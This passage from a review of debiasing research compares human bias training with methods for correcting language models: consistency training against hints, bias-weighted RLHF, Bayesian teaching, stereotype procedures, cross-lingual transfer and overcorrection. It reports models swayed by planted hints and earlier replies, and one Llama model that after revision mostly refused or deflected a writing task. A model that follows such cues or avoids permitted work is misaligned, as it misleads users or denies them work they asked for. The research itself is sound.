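The averages also hide changes in opposite directions. After the models were trained with the original method, arguments for a wrong option swayed Gemma 9 percentage points more often and Llama 23 points more often, although GPT-3.5 Turbo had improved slightly on that bias. With a planted earlier reply, Gemma improved by 40 points and Llama by 17, whereas GPT OSS got worse in the experiment by Imran and colleagues, which trained on a different bias. The biases that improved in one model are therefore a poor guide to which will improve in another. Gupta and colleagues wrongly predicted that the original method would transfer best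 on Gemma.

### The same hint in a different place

In another test, Gupta and colleagues used 400 questions, six wordings of the hint and four positions for it. The table shows the percentage by which each method reduced the effect of wrong hints, with Gemma first and Llama second. A negative number means the model followed hints more than before training.

| Method | Before the question (as in training) | Just before the options | Just after the options | End of the prompt |
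|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original method | 95 / 72 | 89 / 46 | 40 / −15 | 18 / −21 |
| Matching activations | 92 / 93 | 79 / 70 | 13 / 10 | 9 / 7 |
| Matching attention | 91 / 92 | 78 / 67 | 6 / 7 | 3 / 5 |
| Rate matching | 92 / 97 | 92 / 92 | 54 / 75 | 38 / 62 |

After training with some of these methods, a hint at the end of the prompt influenced the model almost as much as before. The hint's wording mattered much less than its position. When the hint came before the options, the methods worked about as well on three wordings that never appeared in training as on three from the same family as the training hints.

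Late hints' greater strength before training doesn't explain the result. When Gupta and colleagues compared only early and late hints of about equal initial strength, matching activations on Llama still removed 82% of the effect of hints before the options and 17% of the effect of hints after them.

Neither way of forecasting how a model will generalize predicts these results well. Moving a hint changes none of the prompt's words, so a forecast based on shared words would predict that the correction holds better when the hint is moved than when it is reworded, which is the reverse of what happened. The human record doesn't help much either. Someone who has learned to ignore another person's guess would presumably ignore it whether it came before or after the options, but psychologists haven't tested debiasing training in this way.

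Developers can partly fix the problem by varying where the hint appears in training, as Chua and colleagues did. When Gupta and colleagues put training hints in all four places, the original method also worked on hints at the end of the prompt for both models. On Llama, however, it then worked only half as well on hints at the start.

Another change had an even larger effect on Gemma. The standard version of the original method trains the model to predict the words of the prompt as well as the answer. When Gupta and colleagues trained on the answer alone, the effect of hints at the start of the prompt fell by 98% and that of hints at the end by 85%, even though every training hint had come at the start. Like all the methods, this version weakened the effect of correct hints as well as wrong ones. It also left out the ordinary instructions and used a learning rate ten times higher, so it is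 uncertain which change was responsible. Together, the three changes more than doubled the transfer ratio for untrained material, from 0.33 to 0.79, and none has an obvious counterpart in a course for people.

### Is the bias gone or only weaker?

Earlier work had traced the effect of hints in these models to a few attention heads, components that carry information from one part of the text to another. Gupta and colleagues reset these heads to the values they had on the neutral prompt. In the trained models, this corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining errors caused by hints, while resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. Training had weakened the influence of hints, but the models still used the same heads to carry them.

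If the pathway is still there, later training might strengthen it again. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the corrected models for another 125 steps on ordinary instructions. On Gemma, the four methods lost 19% to 45% of their gains on the trained hint. On Llama, all but rate matching lost more than half.

Most of the relapse seems to be a general effect of the new training, because the original, uncorrected models also became more suggestible after the same fine-tuning. The unadjusted Gemma figures resemble those for people, who lost about a quarter of their gains two or three months after playing *Missing*. Once Gupta and colleagues subtracted the change in the uncorrected models, no method on Gemma had a loss they could distinguish from chance. The largest remaining loss on Llama was 16%, with a 95% interval from −2% to 35%. The relapse therefore isn't good evidence that corrections are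 especially fragile, though a much longer course of fine-tuning could give a different result.

### Discounting feedback that looks biased

Consistency training needs a prompt with a biasing part that can be removed. For many cognitive biases, the prompt has no such part. In a well-known example, people read that Linda studied philosophy and cares about social justice, then say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the second, although it can't be more probable than the first. Deleting the description of Linda would remove the bias, but it would also remove the problem people are asked to solve.

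A model can pick up such errors from people who rate its answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare pairs of answers, and a separate "reward model" learns to give each answer a score that predicts their choices. Developers then train the language model to earn high scores. The usual formula for the raters' choices is:

probability of choosing A over B = logistic(*β* × (score of A − score of B))

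The logistic function, 1 ÷ (1 + e^−*x*), turns any number into a probability. The "rationality parameter" *β* describes how reliably raters choose the better answer. At *β* = 0, they choose at random. Developers normally use the same *β* for every comparison.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, gave each comparison its own value:

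*β* = logistic(*k* × (*θ* − *D*))

Another language model, acting as a judge, estimates *D*, the probability that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias. The threshold *θ* sets the level of *D* at which the discount takes effect, and *k* sets how steep the discount is. With *k* = 10 and *θ* = 0.5, a choice that looks biased (*D* = 0.9) gets a *β* of 0.02, and one that looks sound (*D* = 0.1) gets 0.98. At the start of training, when the reward model gives both answers the same score, the choice that looks sound affects the scores about 50 times as strongly as the one that looks biased.

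The judge assesses the rater's choice as well as the question, so a rater who correctly says that Linda is more likely to be a bank teller keeps nearly full weight, even though the question often misleads people.

Horter and colleagues simulated raters who chose the biased answer three times out of four. They trained Mistral 7B on this feedback and tested it on 2,900 prompts covering 29 biases. The original model chose the unbiased answer 42.4% of the time. Training with the new weights raised this to 67.6%, while training with a constant *β* of 1 lowered it to 1.8%. The gain over the original model is the better measure of debiasing, because the gap between the two trained models mostly shows how much damage the weights prevented. On Qwen3 8B, the new weights raised the figure from 45.8% to 60.0%.

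To test transfer, Horter and colleagues gave 100 anchoring questions from the larger collection to a model trained on a different set of 205 questions about eight biases. It answered 44.3% correctly, compared with 37.7% for the original model. The training had included anchoring, so this is near transfer, in which the bias stays the same but the questions come from another source.

The gain is statistically significant (p = 0.001), but it is weak evidence of a general correction. The questions had two options, A and B, so guessing should give about 50%, and the trained model still scored below that. It was compared with the original model, not with one that had received ordinary fine-tuning, so some of the gain could come from practice at answering such questions. On new questions from its own training set, the model had improved by 8.3 points, which gives a transfer ratio of 6.6 ÷ 8.3 =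 0.80. That ratio means little, because the 8.3-point gain was measured on only 21 questions and was not statistically significant.

The method also depends on a judge that can recognize the bias. Accuracy was over 80 points higher than with a constant *β* for the 21 biases on which the judge was right more than 85% of the time, but at most one point higher for the four on which it was right less than 55% of the time. Horter and colleagues also used 20 labeled examples of each bias to find cases where the judge was systematically wrong, and reversed its verdicts there. The method therefore requires knowing in advance which biases to look for. By contrast, there is at least some evidence that consistency training reduces biases it did not target.

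In people, practice did more to prevent a bias than learning to recognize it did. An instruction-following version of Mistral 7B, closely related to the model that kept making the errors, served as the judge for the 29 biases. Recognizing a bias also seems easier than avoiding it for models, but a developer can use one model's ability to recognize bias to decide what another model learns.

### How far the results apply to current models

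The studies differ in what they changed between training and test.

| Study | Models | Compared with | Test items | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chua and colleagues, March 2024 | GPT-3.5 Turbo (size not published) | Original model; fine-tuning without hints | About 600 questions for most biases | Questions, bias, answer style |
| Irpan and colleagues, October 2025 | Gemma 2 and 3 (2 to 27 billion parameters); Gemini 2.5 Flash (size not published) | Original model; two other kinds of training | MMLU questions | Questions |
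| Horter and colleagues, 2026 | Mistral 7B; Qwen3 8B | Original model; constant or random *β* | 2,900 prompts; 100 for transfer | Questions, source of questions |
| Imran and colleagues, June 2026 | Llama 3.1 8B; GPT OSS 20B | Original model; fine-tuning without hints | Multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam | Difficulty, bias |
| Gupta and colleagues, October 2026 | Gemma 2 2B; Llama 3.1 8B | Original model; fine-tuning without hints | 1,703 items; 400 questions for place and wording | Questions, bias, wording, place of the hint |

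All of these studies measured bias with multiple-choice questions, and none checked whether a model corrected on multiple choice resists the same bias in open answers. Tests of a changed format are rare after this kind of fine-tuning. Human training has been tested across formats, since the business students at HEC Paris practiced on multiple-choice questions and then had to make and justify a decision.

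Most of these models are small or old by the standards of October 2026, so the exact figures probably won't carry over to current models. The transfer ratio varied with the model, the method and the training settings. The finding that untrained biases improve less than the trained one is more likely to hold, because it appeared in GPT-3.5 Turbo and in nearly every later comparison. The effect of the hint's position is less certain for current models. Gupta and colleagues found it in models that answered with only a letter, and a model that reasons at length might be less sensitive to where the hint appears.

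Corrections can also fail in a new way in reasoning models. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) tested sycophancy with 6,000 prompts based on 2,000 MMLU questions. Some of the answers used to fine-tune a comparison model had no separate reasoning section, so the model learned to skip its reasoning and its performance collapsed.

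## Does a model's correction reach new domains, languages and uses?

Consistency training teaches a model to ignore something in its prompt, whereas a lesson on the law of large numbers gives people a rule for weighing evidence in any subject. Bayesian teaching is the closest equivalent of that lesson for language models. It trains a model to imitate an ideal learner on one task, in the hope that the model will also learn better from evidence on other tasks. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to recommend flights, then tested them on hotels and shopping.

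### Learning what a customer wants

The model acts as a travel agent for a simulated customer. In each of five rounds, it sees three flights that differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and recommends one. The customer then reveals which flight they wanted, without explaining why. A good agent would infer the customer's preferences from these choices and improve its recommendations from round to round.

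The models that Qiu and colleagues went on to fine-tune hardly improved at all. Gemma 2 9B picked the right flight 37% of the time after one round and 37% after five, when guessing would give 33%. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, models without this training often fall back on simple assumptions, such as that everyone wants the cheapest option. This counts as a cognitive bias because it departs systematically from an exact standard, Bayes' rule:

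new belief = old belief × likelihood ÷ total

A belief here is the probability that the customer has particular preferences. The likelihood is the chance that someone with those preferences would have made the choice the agent has just seen. Dividing by the total over all possible customers makes the new beliefs add up to 1.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that only price and duration matter and that there are four possible customers, each with a starting probability of 0.25. The first cares only about price, and the second only about duration. The third gives price twice the weight of duration, and the fourth gives duration twice the weight of price. Prices and durations run from 0 to 1, and everyone prefers low values.

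| Round | Flight | Price | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 1 | B | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 1 | C | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | D | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | E | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 2 | F | 0.1 | 1.0 |

In round 1, the customer who cares only about price would choose A, the one who cares only about duration would choose B, and both of the others would choose C. The actual customer chooses C. The likelihood is therefore 0 for the two who care about a single feature and 1 for the two who care about both, each of whom now has a probability of:

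(0.25 × 1) ÷ (0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 1) = 0.5

In round 2, the ideal agent averages the preferences of the two remaining candidates, which gives price and duration equal weight. The totals are 0.8 for D, 0.7 for E and 1.1 for F, so it recommends E, which has the lowest total. But if the customer gives price twice the weight, the totals are 1.0 for D and 1.2 for both E and F, and the customer chooses D. The recommendation was wrong, but the customer's choice shows which of the two candidates is correct. An agent that always recommended the cheapest flight would have picked A and then F, and been wrong both times.

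Qiu and colleagues programmed an ideal agent for all four features and 624 possible customers. It picked the right flight 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. They then fine-tuned three models on 6,240 conversations in which this agent made the recommendations, including reasonable wrong ones like E. For comparison, they fine-tuned other copies on conversations in which the agent always knew the right answer and would have recommended D. (People who played the agent for some of the same customers, without any training, improved from 39% to 47%.)

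### From flights to hotels and shirts

The hotel task has the same structure as the flight task, with distance from downtown, price, rating and amenities as the four features. The shopping task is much less similar, because it uses real products with written descriptions, and the customer might want a shirt that is machine washable or a size XL. The table shows how often each model was right after five rounds. The last column divides each model's gain from imitating the ideal agent by its gain on flights.

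| Task | Model | Before fine-tuning | Trained on right answers | Trained on the ideal agent's guesses | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights (trained) | Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% | |
| | Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% | |
| | Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% | |
| Hotels | Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 53% | 66% | 0.74 |
| | Llama 3 8B | 41% | 56% | 65% | 0.65 |
| | Qwen 2.5 7B | 36% | 48% | 59% | 0.74 |
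| Shopping | Gemma 2 9B | 54% | 61% | 73% | 0.49 |
| | Llama 3 8B | 59% | 63% | 70% | 0.30 |
| | Qwen 2.5 7B | 43% | 66% | 69% | 0.84 |

Roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the gain carried over to hotels. The shopping ratios are harder to interpret, partly because the models started higher and had less room to improve. Measured as the share of errors removed, the ratios rise to 0.67 for Gemma, 0.45 for Llama and 0.93 for Qwen.

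Imitating the ideal agent explains little of Qwen's high ratio. Training on right answers alone raised its shopping score by 23 points, a larger gain than on flights, and the ideal agent's guesses added only 3 more. On shopping, the guesses added 12 points for Gemma and 7 for Llama. On hotels, they added 9 to 13 points across the three models, against 13 to 15 on flights, so most of their advantage transferred to a similar task.

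The ideal agent's guesses, even when wrong, make better training material than right answers because its recommendations always follow from the evidence. In the first rounds, nobody could infer the right answer from what the customer has revealed, so a model trained on right answers partly learns to guess confidently. Qiu and colleagues also tested two other explanations for the advantage and rejected both.

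People who had a short lesson on the law of large numbers improved about equally in every subject on an immediate test, while models trained on flights improved less on hotels and usually even less on shopping. Models that Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned directly on shopping did better there than the flight-trained models, so training on flights wasn't a full substitute for training in the new domain.

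Some of the gain disappeared with real customers. Qiu and colleagues asked 500 people to state their preferences and then choose flights. The models trained to imitate the ideal agent improved from round to round and did better than those trained on right answers, but only some of them outperformed the original models. Most people want cheap flights, so assuming that they do was a good guess about real customers, though it had been a mistake with simulated ones. People's choices also didn't always match their stated preferences. For people whose choices did match, the models trained to imitate the ideal agent did much better than the original models.

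### Has the model learned the rule?

A model could recommend the right flight without having formed any beliefs about the customer. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) looked for such beliefs in the same fine-tuned models. On new flight conversations, the Gemma model trained to imitate the ideal agent agreed with it 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the one trained on right answers. Its errors were also more sensible. When it disagreed with the ideal agent, it gave an average probability of 52% to the agent's second choice and 17% to the worst flight, compared with 48% and 26% for the model trained on right answers.

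Tsvilodub and colleagues could also estimate the ideal agent's beliefs from the model's internal signals, most accurately in the middle layers. When they copied these internal beliefs into the model trained on right answers, that model agreed with the ideal agent more often, though still less often than the model the beliefs came from. This is fairly good evidence that the training taught the model something like the rule. But they ran these tests only on flights, so we can't tell whether the same internal beliefs explain the gains on hotels and shopping.

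A model can have accurate information about a customer's preferences and still recommend the wrong flight. When Qiu and colleagues gave the original Gemma the ideal agent's conclusions about the customer, it picked the right flight only 38% of the time. They also fine-tuned a copy to state the customer's preferences without recommending anything. A simple program that used these statements chose correctly 79% of the time, but the model's own recommendations were right only 55% of the time, compared with 76% after training to recommend. People who watched the debiasing video showed a similar gap between recognizing biases and avoiding them.

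### Five human lessons against prejudice

Bayesian teaching takes its rule from probability theory, while *Debias It Yourself* (Raj, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) adapts training designed for people. In 2012, the psychologist Patricia Devine and colleagues combined five methods of reducing prejudice into one program, which treats prejudice as a habit people can break. They reported lasting reductions in implicit racial bias. Raj and colleagues turned each of the five methods into three steps for a model to follow.

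| Lesson for people | Steps for the model |
|---|---|
| Stereotype replacement | Recognize the stereotype, explain why it may be wrong, replace it with a fairer statement |
| Counter-stereotypical imaging | Recognize the stereotype, imagine someone who contradicts it, add concrete details |
| Individuation | Turn from the group to the person, gather details about that person, adjust the judgment |
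| Perspective taking | Take the viewpoint of the person concerned, simulate what they may think or feel, use it in the answer |
| Positive contact | Recall a good experience with a member of the group, describe it, use it to challenge the stereotype |

Stereotypes are a different kind of bias from errors of reasoning such as anchoring. Some tests of stereotyping have a correct answer. For example, a model may read that a man and a woman were late for a meeting and have to say which of them is the secretary. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information. Other tests, such as CrowS-Pairs, only apply a standard of equal treatment. CrowS-Pairs consists of pairs of nearly identical sentences, and a model gets a perfect score if it prefers the stereotypical sentence in exactly half the pairs.

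The two kinds of correction can even conflict. Forecasters learn to start from how often similar events have happened, which gives more weight to the group a case belongs to, while individuation gives the group less weight. We therefore can't use results on stereotypes to predict whether a correction for anchoring will generalize. They may still help answer more general questions, such as whether a model can apply a procedure to subjects missing from its training and whether it does so without a reminder.

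Raj and colleagues had a large model write biased statements about nine kinds of social group, along with a three-step procedure for correcting each one. They used the procedures in three ways: putting one in the prompt, fine-tuning a model on 500 of the corrected examples mixed with 100 ordinary instructions, and letting a model answer before asking it to use a procedure to remove any bias from its answer. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.5 27B. The Qwen model is much more recent than the models in most transfer studies.

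Fine-tuning alone did little. In 18 comparisons with the original models (three models on six measures of bias), it clearly reduced bias in two and clearly increased it in one, and the other 15 were inconclusive. Asking the models to revise their answers, without fine-tuning, clearly reduced bias in 13 comparisons and increased it in one. On Llama 3.1 8B, for example, revision brought the CrowS-Pairs score 11.8 percentage points closer to 50%, compared with 0.7 points for fine-tuning.

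The revision request is a very strong cue because it includes a warning that the answer may be biased and instructions for correcting it. Kahneman's objection that debiasing may fail without a reminder applies well to these models. Revision also takes about twice as long, since the model has to answer twice.

In a small test of open writing, Llama 3.1 8B completed 50 sentences and another model rated the completions for harm from 0 to 6. Fine-tuning alone reduced the average rating from 0.96 to 0.76. Fine-tuning and revision together reduced it to 0.10, but the model then scored 1.94 out of 2 for refusing or deflecting, so it was mostly avoiding the task.

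### Trained on gender, tested on other groups

Raj and colleagues also trained models on examples about gender alone and tested them on other dimensions, such as age, religion and nationality. They report that all five procedures helped and that bias on these other dimensions fell by up to 14.8%.

The abstract gives this figure as a percentage, but the introduction gives it in percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B had an average bias score of about 15 points across the five benchmarks. A 14.8% reduction would lower such a score by about 2 points, while a reduction of 14.8 points would eliminate almost all of the bias. The chart of these results shows percentage reductions relative to the original model, so the figure is probably a percentage. The figure is also the best result, not the average.

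Fine-tuning on all nine dimensions did so little by itself that there was hardly any gain to transfer. Asking the model to revise its answer is more likely to help with other groups, but that would be weak evidence of learning, because an instruction to look for a stereotype applies to religion as easily as to gender, whatever the model has trained on.

Positive contact carried over best to the other dimensions, although the differences between procedures were small. In people, this lesson depends on a real experience with another person. The model's training examples include sentences such as "I recall a time I worked with a non-binary colleague", but the model had no such experience, so something else must have made the procedure work. Raj and colleagues don't claim that a model reduces its bias in the same sense as a person. Their results show that psychology can be a good source of instructions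 for models, but not that human training results predict how models will respond.

### Prompts that leave the pattern in place

Reminders helped more than fine-tuning in these experiments, but *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons for caution about relying on prompts. The researchers tested four open models, from Mistral 7B to Llama 3 70B, on sentences that mention two occupations and a pronoun, and asked which occupation the pronoun refers to. For each occupation, the bias is the rate at which the model chooses it when the pronoun is male minus the rate when it is female.

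Sivakumar and colleagues measured this bias from the probabilities a model gives to the next words of the sentence, then again with a multiple-choice prompt. Across 40 occupations, the correlation between the two measures was at least 0.94 in every model. It stayed at 0.90 or higher when they varied the examples in the prompt, for instance by including more that contradicted the stereotypes.

But a high correlation only means that the pattern of bias across occupations stays the same, and a prompt can still reduce the bias. If a model's biases for three occupations are 40, 20 and −30 points and a prompt changes them to 20, 10 and −15, the correlation is 1, although the prompt has halved each bias. Something close to this happened with Llama 3 70B, whose average bias fell from 22 to 10 points while the model still leaned toward the same occupations for men and women.

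The pattern was less stable for some other groups. Correlations were as low as 0.42 for questions about nationality and 0.47 for sexual orientation, compared with at least 0.98 for age and socioeconomic status.

Sivakumar and colleagues also tried several prompts designed to reduce bias. Each had strengths, but none worked consistently across models, tasks and groups. Raj and colleagues also got uneven results. Putting a procedure in the prompt moved Qwen's score 2.7 points closer to the ideal on one test of stereotypes, but 6.6 points further away on questions that don't contain enough information to answer. A developer who ran only the first test would have missed that decline.

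### From English to other languages

Most debiasing data is in English, but people use the models in many languages. In *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2024) studied whether the effects of English training carry over to other languages. They evaluated seven models in 20 languages, chose the more suitable ones, and fine-tuned them on English data to reduce stereotypes or toxic text, such as insults and threats.

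Fine-tuning in English on harmless sentences reduced stereotypes in other languages too. Toxic text in those languages became less common only when the models were trained to prefer harmless replies over harmful ones. Neplenbroek and colleagues cite other research from that year that may explain the transfer. It traced toxic text in different languages to a shared region of the model. If English training weakens that region, toxic text should become less common in any language that uses it.

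Transfer was weaker in languages with little pre-training text. The amount of pre-training text in a language predicted transfer to some extent, and did so better than a measure of how similarly the model represents the same sentence in two languages. A correction may help little if the model knows the language poorly, just as the medical students' rule may have helped little without enough medical knowledge to apply it.

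Wherever the correction transferred, the quality of the models' writing in other languages fell. In one example, a model gave a toxic reply to a German prompt before the training and a harmless one afterward, but the second reply wasn't in German. Neplenbroek and colleagues counted toxicity only in replies in the right language, so such switches can't explain the reductions they measured. The switches are still a serious problem for someone who doesn't read English.

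The transfer also depended on which kinds of stereotype the English data covered. Raj and colleagues concluded the opposite from training on gender alone, but this result fits the record of human debiasing training better. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the languages in which corrections fail may be different today. Several models also showed only mild stereotyping before correction, preferring the stereotypical sentence in 57% to 62% of the CrowS-Pairs items, where 50% is ideal. That leaves little room to measure an improvement.

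### Later training instead of the passage of time

After a company corrects a model's bias, others often fine-tune the model, for example to sort job applications or answer medical questions, and this further training may undo the correction.

Well before today's chatbots appeared, researchers disagreed about whether a correction lasts through fine-tuning, a dispute that Sivakumar and colleagues summarize. Jin and colleagues reported in 2021 that reducing a model's bias before fine-tuning it for a task could make it fairer at that task. Several other groups found that a model's biases before fine-tuning barely predicted its biases afterward. If those groups are right, the fine-tuning data largely determines how biased the model ends up, and correcting it beforehand achieves little.

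The conflict may come from how the studies measured bias. Most of them used one test before fine-tuning and a quite different one afterward, so a weak correlation could mean either that the bias had changed or that the tests measured different things. The studies also mostly used small models that fill in missing words, which differ in design from the models behind chatbots.

Sivakumar and colleagues avoided the first problem by using the same measure throughout. They compared pre-trained models with versions fine-tuned to follow instructions. Fine-tuning reduced gender bias somewhat, but for Mistral and Falcon the correlation between the two versions was above 0.98. Itzhak and colleagues similarly found that pre-training explained a model's pattern of biases better than its fine-tuning data did.

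Corrections may not survive as well as these biases did. The biases came from pre-training on an enormous amount of text, while a correction may come from a few hundred or a few thousand examples. If the original bias is so hard to change, it might well return once the corrective training stops.

To find out, researchers have to put the original model through the same later training as the corrected one:

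share of the correction retained = (bias of original − bias of corrected, after later training) ÷ (bias of original − bias of corrected, before later training)

Suppose the original model's bias is 40% and the corrected model's is 20%. After both train on the same unrelated material, their biases are 30% and 18%. The corrected model's advantage over the original has shrunk from 20 points to 12, so it has kept only 60% of the correction, even though its own bias fell by 2 points.

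Gupta and colleagues made this kind of comparison after consistency training and found no loss they could clearly distinguish from chance, but their later training lasted only 125 steps. Neither the Bayesian teaching study nor *Debias It Yourself* included such a test. The Bayesian teaching study would suit one well because it trained models on flights and also tested them on hotels and shopping. If models resemble the people Fong and Nisbett taught, fine-tuning them on unrelated material should reduce their gains on hotels and shopping proportionally more than their gain on flights.

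## Can a correction spread to cases where it does harm?

The further a correction spreads, the more likely it is to reach cases where the original judgment was sound. Suppose a physician learns in a course on confirmation bias to look for evidence against every first diagnosis. This helps when the first diagnosis is wrong. But if the physician starts ordering extra tests for obviously broken wrists, or drops correct diagnoses because of one stray result, the lesson does harm. This is overcorrection, and it would look like success on a questionnaire made up only of cases where people are usually biased.

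Hal Arkes argued in *Costs and Benefits of Judgment Errors* (1991) that many biases are side effects of mental habits that usually serve people well. People use quick strategies because careful ones often take more effort than the gain in accuracy justifies. They also recall associated facts automatically, which is usually useful but sometimes brings irrelevant ones to mind. Training that weakens such a habit everywhere reduces its benefits along with its errors.

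For example, Soll, Milkman and Payne (2016) mention that people put off saving for retirement partly because they think investments grow in a straight line. At 7% a year, $100 grows to $114.49 after two years, and a straight-line estimate of $114 is nearly right. After 40 years, it grows to about $1,497, and the straight-line estimate of $380 is far too low. Someone who learned only to "guess much higher" would plan better for retirement but badly overestimate next year's balance.

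### Better discrimination or more suspicion?

Signal detection theory separates an improvement in judgment from a general change in attitude. Suppose that people read a mixture of true and false claims and flag those they think are false. The hit rate, *H*, is the share of false claims they flag. The false-alarm rate, *F*, is the share of true claims they flag by mistake. Two quantities describe their performance:

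sensitivity: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

criterion: *c* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] ÷ 2

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity measures how well people tell false claims from true ones, and it is 0 if they flag both equally often. (It is unrelated to the *d* used earlier for effect sizes.) The criterion measures how much evidence people need before they flag a claim, so a lower criterion means they are more suspicious.

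Now suppose that a course raises the hit rate from 80% to 90%, while false alarms rise from 30% to about 47%:

before: *d′* = 0.842 − (−0.524) = 1.37 and *c* = −(0.842 − 0.524) ÷ 2 = −0.16

after: *d′* = 1.282 − (−0.084) = 1.37 and *c* = −(1.282 − 0.084) ÷ 2 = −0.60

People catch more false claims, but only because they have become more suspicious of everything. If half of the claims are false, their accuracy drops from 75% to 72%. If one claim in ten is false, it drops from 71% to 57%, because most of what they now flag is true. A lower threshold for flagging can still be worthwhile where a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, as in screening for a dangerous disease.

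Both calculations require test items of both kinds. The trained students at HEC Paris made better decisions about the car race and were less confident in them, but a single case can give at most a hit rate.

### Games against misinformation

Researchers have argued most about this distinction in studies of "inoculation" games, which expose players to the tricks of misinformation to help them recognize those tricks later. In *Bad News*, for instance, the player builds a following by spreading fake news. Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation* describes the objection to the early studies, which reported that players got better at identifying false stories but did not account for changes in how often players rejected true ones.

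Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified inoculation interventions do not improve discrimination*, reanalyzed existing studies of *Bad News* and a similar game, *Go Viral!*. In a typical study, people rated the reliability of true and fake news items before and after playing, and a control group often played an irrelevant game. Each possible cutoff between "reliable" and "unreliable" on the rating scale gives a hit rate and a false-alarm rate. Plotting these pairs produces a curve, and the area under it measures discrimination, the ability to tell true news from fake, across all cutoffs. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham found no improvement in discrimination and concluded that the games are less effective than researchers had thought and may even be counterproductive.

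Four teams later repeated an early *Bad News* experiment with more true tweets than the original included. In all four replications, the game reduced belief in true tweets by the same or almost the same amount as belief in false tweets. This is close to the pattern in the worked example.

Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, reached the opposite conclusion in February 2026. They reanalyzed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos improved discrimination without making people more suspicious overall. (One of the researchers, Sander van der Linden, helped create *Bad News*.)

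This analysis is much larger, so it can detect improvements too small for a single replication to find. The choice of news items may also explain some of the disagreement. A player who learns to distrust emotional language will get better at telling true news from false if only the false items are emotional, but will reject both if the true items are emotional too. On this view, the games teach a rule that works on some collections of news and overcorrects on others, and a teacher couldn't tell from a good average which kind the students will meet.

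Feedback may reduce the harm. In four experiments, *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation* compared *Bad News* and another game, *Harmony Square*, with and without feedback exercises. Players who did the exercises were better at telling real news from misinformation, mainly because they recognized more of the real news. The successful lessons on analogies and statistics never included such a comparison. The exercises also add practice, so feedback may not explain all of the improvement, but the result suggests that trainees need to see cases where their suspicion was wrong.

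### One instruction and 30 biases

Language models can overcorrect in response to an instruction. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B on four families of bias. Their "judgment" family covers 30 biases, with 100 pairs of scenarios for each. In one pair, the model plays a marketing manager who estimates the chance that a line of eco-friendly cleaning products will succeed, in steps of ten points from 0% to 100%. The second version adds a trigger, the news that a competitor has just succeeded with a similar line.

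Huang and colleagues then prefaced the scenarios that had triggers with an instruction to think carefully and rely only on objective facts and expected outcomes. They counted an answer as accurate if it matched the model's answer to the version without the trigger. The table shows the three largest gains and the five largest losses, averaged over the three models.

| Bias | What it means | Accuracy without the instruction | Accuracy with it | Change in points |
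|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illusion of control | Overrating one's influence on events | 16.5% | 24.2% | +7.7 |
| In-group bias | Favoring one's own group | 44.7% | 51.7% | +7.0 |
| Framing effect | Deciding differently when the wording changes | 17.7% | 24.3% | +6.6 |
| Negativity bias | Giving too much weight to bad news | 30.8% | 19.2% | −11.6 |
| Halo effect | Letting one good quality color everything else | 57.9% | 44.6% | −13.4 |
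| Mental accounting | Treating money differently depending on its source or purpose | 33.4% | 16.8% | −16.6 |
| Disposition effect | Selling investments that have risen and keeping those that have fallen | 82.4% | 62.8% | −19.6 |
| Hyperbolic discounting | Giving too much weight to immediate rewards | 42.8% | 21.8% | −21.0 |

Accuracy fell by 4.4 points across the whole judgment family. Debiasing prompts worked much better against the models' tendency to choose the first option.

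The gains in the table are less impressive than they look, because each percentage comes from about 300 answers. If those answers were independent and the instruction had no effect, the largest of 30 apparent gains would be about 7 or 8 points by chance. The losses are too large to be explained by chance.

Huang and colleagues suggest that the instruction interferes with valid heuristics in reasoning about money and time. This is Arkes's argument applied to models, and it is plausible for hyperbolic discounting, the disposition effect and mental accounting. It doesn't obviously explain why the halo effect and negativity bias also got much worse.

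The scoring is a more serious problem, because it doesn't compare answers with the truth. A competitor's success with a similar product is evidence that such products can sell, so a sensible manager would raise the estimate a little. But a model gets full marks for ignoring the news and not for raising its estimate by ten points. The projection questions for *Missing* had a similar flaw, because people who underestimated agreement got full marks.

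An instruction to think carefully might make a model more cautious in every estimate, whether or not the scenario contains a trigger. Its answers would then match the original ones less often without being any worse. The 21-point drop therefore shows that the instruction changed many answers about immediate rewards, but it is weaker evidence that the instruction made them worse. A better test would give the instruction with both versions of each scenario and include some triggers that should change the answer and some that should not.

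### Less bias from a damaged model

Huang and colleagues also tried to remove bias by changing the models' internal signals while they worked, a technique called activation steering. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed in whether they encouraged or discouraged a mental shortcut, and averaged the difference in activations between the two. Then they subtracted some of that difference as the model answered:

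new activation = old activation − *α* × direction of the bias

Here *α* sets the strength. At the best settings, this reduced the share of biased answers by 26% to 32% on Llama and Qwen.

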